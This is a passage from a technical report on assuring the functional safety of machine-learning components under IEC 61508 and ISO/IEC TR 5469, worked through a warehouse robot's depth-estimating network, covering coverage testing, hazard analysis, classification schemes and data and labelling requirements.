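A tester tries a reading of 0.5. All three neurons return zero, the output is 0.5 and the robot stops. At a reading of 3, the neurons return 2, 1.5 and 1, so the output is 3 + 8 − 12 + 4 = 3 and the robot drives on. Both results are correct. Together, the two tests run every statement and take both sides of every branch, because each neuron is at zero in one test and above zero in the other, and the robot stops in one and drives on in the other. Each decision contains a single condition, so MC/DC is also complete. If the tester also tried every whole metre from 0 to 10, all eleven distances would be correct.

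| True distance (m) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output (m) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 3 |
| Should the robot stop? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does it stop? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The network estimates the distance to a person 1.5 metres away as 3.5 metres, and the robot keeps driving when a person is between 1.2 and 2 metres away. If the developers had trained the network only on examples at whole metres, its training error would be zero.

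A programmer who wanted this behaviour would probably write a special rule for distances between 1 and 2 metres, and branch coverage would then require a test in that range. Full coverage can also miss a wrong formula in ordinary software, but ordinary programs rarely contain a bump like this by accident.

Researchers have tried to adapt coverage to networks. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki pointed to neuron coverage, then a new measure, which counts the neurons that at least one test has activated. In the example, a single reading of 3 metres activates all the neurons. A stricter measure would require tests to produce every combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur. The example has four, and the whole-metre tests miss the one in which only the first neuron is active. That combination covers readings between 1 and 1.5 metres, so the stricter measure would lead the tester to the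 fault. But 1,000 such neurons could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰¹, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

TR 5469 accepts structural coverage for the libraries and for the code that describes the model. It says the measure has less "expressiveness" there than in traditional code, which understates the limitation.

### Black-box testing, probabilistic testing and proof

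Black-box testers choose their inputs from the requirements and ignore the code. They divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, test a member of each, and add values near the boundaries. This catches the fault in the three-neuron network. The requirement has a boundary at 2 metres, so a tester would try 1.99, get 2.03 from the network, and see the robot drive on.

That success is partly luck. If all three thresholds were one metre lower, the bump would lie between 0 and 1 metre, and the network would pass the boundary test and every whole-metre test. It would still report 2.5 metres for somebody half a metre away. With a large network, a tester would have no way to tell from the design that this range needed testing.

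Safety standards for software have no rule for how many tests a finished model may fail. ISO 26262 treats each failed software test as serious because programmers can repair every error they know of. For hardware, it accepts a very low failure rate because parts wear out. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that a trained model typically fails some of its tests even when the developers consider it finished. Suppose a detector misses people in 40 of 10,000 test images. The software rules would have the developers examine all 40, but retraining the detector to fix them can make it fail on other images. Salay and Czarnecki would also have developers check why tests pass. A detector that has learned to look for reflective vests can pass its tests but miss a visitor who isn't wearing one.

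Probabilistic testing transfers best to trained models. The tester draws inputs as they would occur in service and uses the number of failures to bound the failure probability. This does not require reading the design, so the method still works when the design is unreadable. According to TR 5469, developers should define the target probability and the test set, and look for unintended behaviour as well as success at the task. The result holds only for the conditions that the sample represents, and a claim at SIL 2 needs a very large sample. Salay and colleagues add that a true error rate is a long-run figure, so a vehicle may do worse over the finite series of inputs it meets.

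A formal proof shows that a property holds for every input. This is easy to check for the three-neuron network because its output is a straight line between thresholds. Checking the four pieces shows that the output reaches 2 at a reading of 1.2, which disproves the claim that the robot always stops in time. Specialized tools extend such proofs to larger networks, but TR 5469 calls a proof "hardly possible" for a whole AI application because of its size. A proof also requires stating the property in terms of the input, which is simple for a distance reading but very hard for "an image that contains a person".

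### Change control

Before engineers change a safety program, IEC 61508-3 has them analyse what the change will affect. Afterwards they recheck the module they changed and the modules that depend on it. TR 5469 accepts these steps for AI and sensibly advises developers to list the events that could force a change, such as anomalies in service, and to write a protocol, before releasing the model, for changing it.

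Record keeping still works fully on a trained model, provided the records cover enough. The IET lists data, algorithm development, third-party libraries and AI tools among the items to place under configuration control. Even with these records, a second training run may not produce the same model. Salay and colleagues explain that training on the same data can produce different solutions. These may behave alike but have quite different internal structures, so engineers cannot readily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

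Impact analysis works less well, because retraining affects the whole model. Suppose the old version was wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 100. All 100 might be images that the old version got right, and some might show people at close range. Regression testing therefore has to compare the versions image by image. Under Annex A, whether complete revalidation is needed depends on the impact of the change, which the engineers cannot work out beforehand.

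### What hazard analyses find and miss

Hazard analyses work only if someone can name what can go wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, write down how each can fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to everything that passes between the parts.

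At system level, these methods work on the warehouse robot much as they always did. For example, the team can apply them to the depth image. "No" image means that the software must stop the robot by default. "Less" distance than the true one causes needless stops, while "more" distance can lead to an injury. "Late" is dangerous too, because at 1.5 metres per second an image that is half a second old misses 75 centimetres of travel. The team can find all of this without knowing how the network works inside. Salay and colleagues concluded that a machine learning component has only one failure mode, a wrong output for some input. They saw no need for a new kind of failure analysis, because most software failures take the same form.

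A fault tree can also set a target failure rate for the network. The protective stop is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. If the brake, cameras and processor together account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ of that (an invented figure), 7 × 10⁻⁷ remain for the network. At ten encounters an hour, that allows one dangerous error in about 14 million encounters. The tree cannot show whether the network meets this target, because the box marked "wrong distance" has no causes below it that could be assigned a failure rate.

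Engineers can look for causes in the training process instead, and TR 5469 recommends an FMEA of the steps in that process. One step for the depth network is to record true distances with a laser scanner. Laser light passes through glass, so the scanner may record the distance to the wall behind a glass door. The network would then learn to overestimate the distance to glass doors. An engineer who anticipates this can check the data and correct them. The FMEA covers only the causes that somebody thinks of, but it gives the team specific faults to look for.

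The methods stop working inside the model. An FMEA of a relay can list "stuck open" and "stuck closed". An FMEA of the three-neuron network might list "first neuron stuck at zero", but that fault would make the robot stop for everything, at any distance, so the engineer would record a safe failure. The robot runs into people only when the neuron works as designed. The FMEA misses this fault because it lists broken parts, and the output can be wrong when no part is broken.

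Khlaaf makes a similar objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas a model's failures are systematic and emerge from the model as a whole. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems. That goes too far for a system such as the robot, where these methods identify the dangerous direction of error and set a target, but the objection is sound against any FMEA presented as covering the model's own mistakes.

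Accidents can happen even when every component, including the network, works correctly. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw this lesson from decades of research on disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that a model's benchmark scores describe a component and cannot establish that the system is safe. In the warehouse, a newly polished floor could lengthen the robot's stopping distance even if the network measures correctly and the brake meets its specification. Workers who have seen the robot stop many times may also start to step in front of it. Salay and colleagues noted that ISO 26262 counts only harm from malfunctions as a hazard, and they wanted a broader definition that covers such behaviour. Khlaaf recommends adding methods that examine interactions, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

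### How a model learns and what it learns

Khlaaf's main argument applies to all the techniques above. Accepting careful development in place of a measured failure rate is reasonable if the way people design and write a program determines what it does. Khlaaf argues that the design of a trained model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. A developer could therefore follow every recommended technique without making dangerous behaviour less likely. Better formal methods would not solve this problem unless they also covered where the data came from and what happened to them.

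For instance, training the three-neuron network on examples at whole metres could produce the bump, while training it on examples every ten centimetres would very probably bring it close to the right answer. The architecture, the training program and every design document would be identical in both cases.

Design does settle some of what a model learns, so "only" is too strong. Salay and Czarnecki advise developers to choose architectures with useful properties built in, such as convolutional networks, which respond to a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in an image. Removing the three neurons from the example would leave a network that could not produce a bump at all. But such choices constrain a large perception network loosely, and its ability to tell a person from a pallet still comes from the data. Khlaaf is right about that, and this dependence on data undermines the claim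 to a SIL more than the loss of any single technique does.

### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508-3

The second edition of IEC 61508-3 (IEC, 2010) mentions AI by name in one row of its software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use it at those levels with a written justification that the assessor accepts.

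The row's title and its place in the table suggest that it covers only software that uses AI to correct faults in a running system, though Analog Devices treats it as the standard's key guidance on AI in general. The robot's depth network measures distances and does not correct faults, so the 2010 edition, read literally, has no rating for it. In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508, and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. The lack of a rating does not mean that the network is permitted. It is still software, so the rest of the tables apply to it, with all the difficulties described above.

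The third edition may change the row, which TR 5469 lists as under review, but IEC does not mention it among the main changes. Those changes do include a separate annex on "data driven systems". In IEC 61508, that phrase has meant a fixed program that engineers configure with data, such as a signalling system that reads a table of the track layout. A draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 has an annex on "systems configured by application data", which fits that meaning. The phrase "data driven systems" is therefore no evidence that the new edition will explain how to treat a trained model.

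IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

The railway software standard, EN 50716, has a similar table row with the broader title "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". *Railway Applications* outlines a planned amendment. It would clarify that the table covers the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, and it would give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

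## Deciding case by case whether the established methods still reduce risk

To judge whether a particular machine is acceptable, an engineer needs to know what its trained model is used for, as well as which techniques weaken or fail on it. The same network could trigger a robot's brake or count pallets, and its mistakes matter far more in the first job. TR 5469 therefore grades each AI element on two scales. The technology class describes how far known methods can establish the element's safety properties, and the usage level describes how directly the element affects a safety function. TR 5469 offers this scheme only as an example, and assigning a class does not authorize the use of AI, which some functional safety standards forbid outright.

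### Classes and usage levels

The engineer first splits the system into technology elements and classifies each one, because a library and the model that runs on it can belong to different classes. An element is in Class I, the only class that Annex A covers, if the existing functional safety standards suffice for it. It is in Class II if those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the rest of the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if the standards do not suffice and no known methods would provide the remaining risk reduction.

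On the warehouse robot, the arithmetic libraries and a braking rule with hand-set parameters are in Class I. A small learned model can also be in Class I once engineers have analysed it. Deep networks are usually in Class II or III.

The usage level depends on what the AI does in the finished system or during its development.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example around the warehouse robot | May it learn in service? |
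|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A depth network triggers the protective stop | No |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions | A network checks whether a laser scanner has become dirty | No |
| B1 | Serves only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the code of the protective stop | No |
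| B2 | Serves only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts the code of a warning display | No |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A network slows the robot early when people are near | No |
| D | Stays outside and has no effect, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An optimiser on a separate computer plans deliveries | Yes |

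At Levels A1 to C, the approach depends on the AI element's class. For a Class I element, engineers apply the existing standards. For a Class II element, they start from the same risk reduction concepts and add requirements that suit the case. TR 5469 offers no approach for a Class III element, because no adequate set of properties and methods was known when the report was published. At Level D, engineers apply the existing standards to the safety function and to whatever prevents the AI from interfering with it, and the AI can be of any class.

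Within each class, usage levels A1 to C all lead to the same entry, and only the step down to D changes it. The choice among A1 to C can still influence which extra requirements a Class II element needs, but TR 5469 does not specify how, so engineers have to work that out.

### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

For a Class II element, engineers find the extra requirements by dividing the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from those data and from human knowledge, and processing that produces an output. At each stage, they name the properties they want, break each property into topics, choose methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They still follow the safety life cycle, but this process makes them examine the data and the learning as well as the code.

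For the robot's depth network, TR 5469 names six properties and marks the stages at which each matters. Specifiability, meaning whether anyone can state what the network must do, matters at all three stages. Robustness, meaning how well the network copes with disturbed inputs, matters at the first and third. Domain shift, a difference between the training environment and the warehouse, matters during learning and output. In total, TR 5469 marks twelve combinations of property and stage.

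TR 5469 works through one of them, the verifiability of the output. To assess the network's performance, the team defines what counts as a correct output and which inputs the assessment covers. The resulting criteria are performance measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. To decide when verification is complete, the team uses a stopping rule that it fixes in advance.

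An example with invented figures shows how a team might turn "sequences of images" into a usable criterion. Suppose the protected zone begins two metres ahead and the cameras take ten images a second. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 1.05 metres to stop, which leaves 0.95 metres to spare. It travels 15 centimetres between images, so it can misjudge a stationary person in six consecutive images and still stop in time, but a seventh error leads to contact. To leave a margin, the team could require that the network never be wrong in more than three consecutive images, and then test how often it breaks that limit.

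Such a criterion still has to connect to tolerable risk. TR 5469 calls for an overall acceptance argument that ties the criteria to principles that do not depend on the technology. One is ALARP, which requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which compares a new system with the one it replaces. If the depth network replaced a laser scanner, GAMAB would require the new stop to protect people at least as well overall.

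### Five cases around the same warehouse

TR 5469 places the depth network that triggers the stop at Level A1, because conventional software stops the motor based on the network's distances, with no person in between. It assigns the network to Class II because engineers can identify methods for each desired property. It gives the same two grades to a camera network in a car's protective braking layer. The list of desired properties for that network is slightly different and includes diversity, which raises the question of how different two networks have to be before they stop making the same mistakes.

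Suppose a laser scanner triggers the stop, and the depth network is used only for diagnosis, comparing its distances with the scanner's to detect a dirty or misaligned lens. The network is still in Class II, but its usage level is now A2. How much this helps depends on how much the safety system relies on the diagnosis.

Suppose the scanner is allowed to contribute at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. If it develops dangerous faults at 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, it meets the limit without the network, which is then a minor extra. If it develops them at 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, the stop meets its target only if the network catches at least 65% of them in time. TR 5469 acknowledges that the evaluation can change in this way. It does not discuss a diagnosis that halts the robot automatically. Such a halt looks like a decision by the AI, although it is in the safe direction.

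An assessor may also object to the network at either level. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers read the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as advising against AI even for diagnosis.

**A language model that helps write safety software.** A model that drafts code for the protective stop is at Level B1, since developers use it only during development and the finished function stops the robot automatically. Its class is harder to settle. If it is treated as a general-purpose model, there is a good case for putting it in Class III, because nobody can list everything developers might ask it to do, and the scheme would then offer no way to proceed.

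That result seems too strict, because the model never runs on the robot. The robot runs ordinary code, and the techniques in IEC 61508-3 work on it as they always have. If people trace, review and test every line as thoroughly as the SIL requires, those checks can serve as the complementary methods that Class II demands. Class II at B1 is then a fair classification for this task.

Testing may not reduce risk if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. Suppose the model leaves the reaction time out of the stopping distance and uses v²/(2a), which gives 0.75 metres instead of 1.05. Its tests may also check for 0.75 metres, in which case they will all pass. A reviewer who calculates the distance from the requirement will find the missing 30 centimetres.

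**A controller that learns in service.** Suppose that, because floors differ, the robot estimates its braking from experience and uses the estimate to decide how early to stop. The controller directly affects the protective stop, so it is at Level A1, which rules out learning in service whatever the model's class. Even a model with one readable parameter, which would be in Class I if frozen, is excluded while it keeps learning.

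This learning can make the robot unsafe. If the robot has learned that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared and then meets a wet floor that allows only 1, it will calculate a stopping distance of 0.86 metres but need 1.43. Engineers could still allow the learning if they fixed the stopping distance in the safety function at 1.43 metres, for the worst floor they permit, and let the learned value adjust only how smoothly the robot brakes in normal driving. They could also collect the data in service, train a new version offline and release it as a controlled change.

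TR 5469 is inconsistent about such systems. Its table allows no learning in service at levels A1 to C, while a later passage says only that engineers consider adaptive systems "very carefully" before using them at those levels. A team that wanted to use the controller unchanged could cite the later passage, but following the table is more cautious.

**An optimiser segregated from the safety function.** The last case is a program that plans delivery routes on a separate computer and cannot change anything in the robot's safety controller. Despite this separation, it can fall under Level C rather than Level D, because TR 5469 gives an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of Level C. A route planner can raise that rate by sending the robot down a busier aisle.

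If new routes triple the ten encounters an hour, a stop that only just met its target of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour will have 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the band for SIL 1. The optimiser will have made the robot more dangerous without changing the safety controller. Assigning the optimiser to Level D would be much easier to justify if engineers had designed the stop for the busiest possible route. With at most 60 encounters an hour, for example, the stop would need to fail less than once in 60 million encounters. The optimiser could then be in any class and could even learn in service.

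### Changing the level without changing the network

The first two cases involve the same kind of network in the same class, and redesign can move it further down the levels. Suppose the designers assign the whole protective stop to a laser scanner and conventional software. The depth network now only slows the robot when it sees someone in the distance, so many encounters never require a stop. This use puts the network at Level C, which TR 5469 also uses for AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk.

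The designers must then set the scanner's failure target without taking credit for the network. If the network resolves nine out of ten encounters early, the scanner has to stop the robot only once an hour. A scanner allowed to fail once in a million demands, instead of once in ten million, is adequate only while the network keeps demands that low. Choosing that weaker target would make the network's failure critical again, and the argument for Level C would fail.

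The change may also leave a hazard uncovered. A scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height can miss a worker who reaches down from a platform, which may be why the designers chose cameras. If they keep the scanner, they need another measure for that event, and if that measure is the network, its use there is again classed as A1, whatever its role in other events.

At Level D, the network might only count pallets for the stock records, with no connection to the safety controller and no influence on routes. It is now easy to justify, because safety no longer depends on it at all. (A later part of the report deals with how to build the segregation and monitors that such redesigns need.)

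Handing the decision to a person can also move an AI element out of A1, at least on paper. In the earlier example, the robot had 0.95 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.6 seconds, too little time for anyone to reliably confirm a stop. Even with more time, a person can make matters worse. TR 5469 describes a driver who, unaware of black ice, takes over because the automated car seems to be driving too carefully.

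### What the class depends on

Class III is defined only by the absence of known methods. A researcher could move a network from Class III to Class II by publishing a convincing technique, even though the network would be just as likely to overlook someone as before. An assessor who has not heard of the technique would still assign the network to Class III.

Safety engineers already accept that some judgments depend on when they are made, since tolerable risk is defined by the current state of the art. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects the burden of justification to shift in the same way. Kindermann writes that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain why, but some day might instead have to explain an accident that AI would have prevented.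 It would help if every classification recorded its date and the methods behind it, so that a later assessor could check whether the reasons still hold.

The lack of numerical thresholds is a more serious weakness. TR 5469 says that a robot developer needs performance measures at pixel and image level, but sets no value the network must reach. In the car example, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%, but no limit is given for how much the labels may differ. Two teams could both report a Class II network even if one accepted an error in every thousand images and the other an error in every ten million.

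The published examples do not fully support their conclusions either. The robot and car grids each have twelve combinations of property and stage, but TR 5469 analyses only one in each. For the robot, it asserts that the same analysis works for the rest. The robot example is also inconsistent about which properties to examine. Its list includes transparency, but its grid has explainability instead, and TR 5469 carefully distinguishes the two elsewhere.

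Networks can also behave differently even when their training data meet the same criteria. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a message sent to a safety engineers' mailing list while the draft was open for comment, Ladkin (2022) cited a Cambridge group around Ross Anderson that had got different behaviour from the same training data by changing only their order.

Neither scale includes the SIL. A stop that needs SIL 1 and a stop that needs SIL 3 are both at Level A1 if a network triggers them. Engineers consider the SIL only later, when they use the existing standards to choose the requirements for a Class II element. But the class should depend on the SIL too, because methods that are good enough for SIL 1 may be far from adequate for SIL 3. "Class II for a SIL 1 stop in this warehouse" would be more useful than "Class II". Klüver and colleagues describe a proposal by Diemert, Millet,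 Groves and Joyce (2023) that does include the SIL. It combines the level assigned to the function with the complexity of the AI's inputs and the unpredictability of its outputs to set how rigorous the development must be.

TR 5469 also seems to contradict itself on Class III. Its table offers no way to use a Class III element from A1 to C. However, a later clause describes statistical evaluation, in which engineers treat the AI system as a probabilistic mathematical model and calculate a confidence interval for its errors. According to that clause, engineers consider this information when justifying Class II and Class III technologies.

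The definitions resolve most of the conflict. If statistical evidence were enough to show the necessary risk reduction, it would be a known method that works, and the element would belong in Class II. Otherwise, the element would stay in Class III and the evidence would not justify using it. A developer would therefore be misreading the scheme if they cited the later clause to support a Class III brake trigger.

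### Scoring 44 requirements

Klüver and colleagues replace the separate judgements with a score. They listed 44 attributes of a system, such as determinism, coding standards, explanations for users and the number of redundant channels. They described an ideal system for each of SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3, and a fourth system that is unsuitable for safety. A developer rates a real system on the same attributes, and a small neural network finds which of the four it most resembles. Unlike the depth network, this one has readable weights, because they come directly from the experts' table.

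For each ideal, the score is

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (1 + |wᵢaᵢ|), with wᵢ = 0.1 · vᵢ · kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the real system's rating on attribute i, vᵢ is the ideal's rating and kᵢ is the attribute's importance, either 0.5 or 1. The experts' ratings range from −1 to 1. The program also calculates the distance between the real system and each ideal. If the ideal with the highest score is not also the closest to the real system, the result is inconclusive.

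| System that the researchers rated | Ideal with the highest score | Ideal at the shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, deterministic network with explanations | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning without explanations | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Deep learning with the beginnings of explanations | Unsuitable | SIL 1 |
| Rule-based algorithm | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

The split verdict in the third row is arguably the most useful result, since it shows the assessor that the case needs more work. The program also shows developers how far each attribute falls short of the SIL 3 ideal, and TR 5469 offers nothing as convenient.

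The first row is harder to accept because the shallow network got SIL 2 although the researchers had rated its hazard and risk analysis at zero. Without that analysis, nobody would know which hazardous event the function addresses or which SIL it needs, and no competent assessor would discuss SIL 2. The network could still reach SIL 2 because strong ratings compensate for weak ones in the score. With ratings between −1 and 1, a single attribute can add or subtract at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Failing completely on one attribute therefore lowers a score by at most about 0.18, while the ideal SIL 3 system scores 2.68.

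Some ratings are also debatable. The researchers gave both deep learning systems zero for determinism, but a frozen deep network is normally deterministic. A different rating might well change a verdict that is already split. Klüver and colleagues admit they cannot rule out subjective influences, because no broad group of experts chose and weighted the requirements. Their validation confirmed only that the program recognized the four ideals it had learned from, and did not compare any score with a failure rate.

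The score relates the evidence to a particular SIL, which TR 5469 does not do. But similarity to an expert's idea of a SIL 2 system is not evidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours. The method works better as a checklist. Klüver and colleagues plan to reverse it, so that the user enters the required SIL and the program checks whether the system meets its requirements. That would be closer to a real assessment, particularly if some requirements became mandatory, so that strengths elsewhere could not make up for failing them.

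### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 will change

The successor to TR 5469 will turn part of this guidance into requirements. A technical report only provides information, while a technical specification can state what its users must do to conform to it. Regulators and contracts determine whether anyone has to conform. ISO and IEC first planned the successor as a single document. The Serbian standards institute records that this project ended on 6 May 2024, the day ISO registered the first part of a three-part series. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application.

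Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 also covers AI that helps to verify safety functions. This matters for a language model that writes tests as well as code, because TR 5469 mentions only design and development in its scope. DIN also says that engineers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 will therefore supplement IEC 61508 and leave the SIL system in place.

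The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, says Part 2 applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Part 2 will also cover in general terms how security threats can affect safety. BSI reports that Part 3 keeps the scope of the original document. A joint working group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the series.

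In October 2025, shortly before the group met in Sydney, Kindermann described some of its thinking. Some people think risk reduction below SIL 1 should not be regulated too strongly. Kindermann was more worried about developers who feed data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well. He wanted to ask them for requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that their concept is valid, and said TS 22440 was heading in this direction. Such demands could affect the robot's early slowing function at Level C, which reduces risk but has no SIL of its own.

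Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and BSI still listed TR 5469 as current in August 2026. The public notices for the series don't mention the technology classes or usage levels, and nothing in them indicates that the series will set numerical thresholds. Until the specification appears, a developer who reports a Class II element has to supply the thresholds and justify them.

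## Evidence from the data, the training process and the model itself

A developer who has to justify a threshold needs evidence about how the model behaves, but has no written specification to check the model against. TR 5469 describes two substitutes. Developers can control how they make the model, by examining the data and each step of training, or they can analyse the finished model until they understand what it does. The second is generally harder, and most of the advice in TR 5469 concerns data and training.

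"What is not in the data cannot be learned," according to TR 5469, and a model probably learns what is in the data, though not always perfectly. Checking the data can therefore prove that a network could not have learned about people on crutches, but not that a network trained on plenty of pictures of them learned the right thing.

### Data requirements derived from hazards

TR 5469 lists four questions that connect the data with the hazard analysis. Do the data contain every hazardous scenario? Do they cover reasonable variations of each scenario? Are there enough diverse examples of each? Do the results stay stable under expected changes to the input?

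For the warehouse robot, the hazard analysis might list a person stepping out from behind a shelf, a person crouching and a person behind a glass door. The team describes each scenario by attributes, such as posture and visibility, and searches the data for matching images. The laser scanner that supplied the true distances did not record posture, so somebody has to add it by hand. The search also can't reveal a scenario that the hazard analysis left out.

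Finding 900 images of crouching people would show only that the scenario is present in the data. All 900 might show the same two workers in one aisle. TR 5469 suggests checking whether attributes outside the scenario's definition, here perhaps the aisle, the time of day and the worker, are unevenly distributed. To check stability, the team can brighten an image slightly, add sensor noise or shift the picture by a few pixels, and see whether the estimated distance to the person stays within tolerance.

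*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to derive data requirements from a hazard, using a car's stop-sign detector as the example. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The vehicle's safety analysis permits a certain number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this, Hawkins derives a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The network itself must then reach a mean average precision of 0.90 over a stated range of weather, light and damage to signs. The last requirements concern the data, including that the images represent what the car's own camera would record and that each labelled box enclose the whole sign even if something hides part of it.

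An assessor can use this chain to trace each data requirement back to the risk of a missed sign. Its weakest part is the 0.90 threshold for mean average precision. This metric combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so a detector can miss more signs and still reach the threshold if it makes fewer false detections. For this reason, Hawkins wants developers to justify that the threshold meets every vehicle requirement.

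The robot's team would face the same problem if it used the average error in distance. A network that is exactly right on 99 images and wrong by five metres on the hundredth has the same average error as a far less dangerous network that is wrong by five centimetres every time. It would be better to limit how often the network overestimates a person's distance by more than, say, 20 centimetres.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts data requirements to systems that learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, instead of from a fixed data set. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and present inputs as the real sensors would. Training must also revisit situations often enough. Instead of data sets, the developers produce plans for training and internal testing, and an independent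 team writes the verification plan.

### Pairwise and full combinations

Suppose the robot's team decides that four conditions matter when someone is near, and gives each three values. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of one condition occur at least once with every value of each other condition, which takes nine scenes.

| Scene | Light | Clothing | Posture | Legs |
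|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Dark | Standing | Visible |
| 2 | Even | Pale | Crouching | Half hidden |
| 3 | Even | Reflective | Carrying a box | Hidden |
| 4 | Dim | Dark | Crouching | Hidden |
| 5 | Dim | Pale | Carrying a box | Visible |
| 6 | Dim | Reflective | Standing | Half hidden |
| 7 | Glare | Dark | Carrying a box | Half hidden |
| 8 | Glare | Pale | Standing | Hidden |
| 9 | Glare | Reflective | Crouching | Visible |

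If the network fails whenever someone wears dark clothing in dim light, scene 4 will expose the failure. But if it fails only when that person is also standing, it can pass all nine scenes. The nine scenes contain 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations, and covering all of them would take 27 scenes. TR 5469 describes pairwise coverage as a measure for a middle level of requirements. At the high level, the team chooses how strict the coverage must be for each risk, and may choose three-way coverage.

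The number of scenes needed grows quickly as more conditions are tested together. Hawkins lists rain, fog and glare with four values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage with three each, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Pairwise coverage needs at least 16 scenes, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs. A standard construction achieves it with 25. Three-way coverage needs at least 64.

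Hawkins requires data for every viable combination, which is much stricter. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, but covering each kind of sign in each combination would take at least 74,304. Even if a quarter of the combinations never occurred in reality, the rest would need more images than the data set contains.

In Hawkins's example, a data check reveals too few images with heavy rain, and the developers fill the gap with synthetic ones. They simulate fog with simple mathematical models, use generative AI for rain and glare, and inspect random samples of the AI-generated images. Inspectors can judge whether the rain looks real to people, but the network may respond to details that people ignore, so some comparison with real rain is still necessary.

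A scene also counts as covered no matter how few images there are of it. Nine photographs of one worker would satisfy the pairwise rule for the robot, but the team would learn very little from them.

### Labels, test sets and training steps

TR 5469 names incorrect labels as one of the primary causes of errors in learning. The depth network gets its labels from a laser scanner, so errors in them are likely to be systematic. If the scanner's clock is a tenth of a second behind the camera's and the robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second, every labelled distance to a stationary object ahead will be wrong by 15 centimetres in the same direction, and more data of the same kind won't average this out.

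When people label the data, a second annotator helps only to the extent that the two annotators make different mistakes. If each independently misses 2% of pedestrians, both will miss the same pedestrian in 0.04% of cases. But if both miss people whose legs are behind a pallet, they could miss close to 2% of the same pedestrians, and their labels would agree almost perfectly. A written rule for labelling partly hidden people prevents these shared mistakes better than a third annotator with the same habits.

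The test images must also be independent of the training images. The robot moves only 15 centimetres between images, so consecutive images are nearly identical. If the team sets aside a random 20% of the images for testing, the probability that the images just before and after a test image are both in the test set is 0.2² = 0.04. The other 96% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set, so the network can pass the test by memorizing the training images. Dividing the data by warehouse or by day avoids this.

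The team can also use cross-validation, dividing the data into, say, five parts and training five networks, each tested on a different part that was left out of its training. An average error of 2% could hide an error of about 1% on four parts and 6% on the fifth, perhaps because the fifth contains the only pictures of glass doors.

Using a test set to choose among finished models can spoil it too. In Hawkins's example, the developers train many candidate detectors and use the internal test data to choose one. If 20 candidates all had a true error rate of 1% and made unrelated mistakes, each would make about ten errors on 1,000 test images, but the best would typically make only about five by luck. The team would choose that candidate and report half its true error rate. Hawkins avoids this problem by using a separate data set for the final verification, created by people outside the development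 work.

Process FMEA, the analysis of how each step in making the model can fail, is a good place to record such problems. For the robot, part of it might look like this:

| Step | Possible mistake | Effect | Check |
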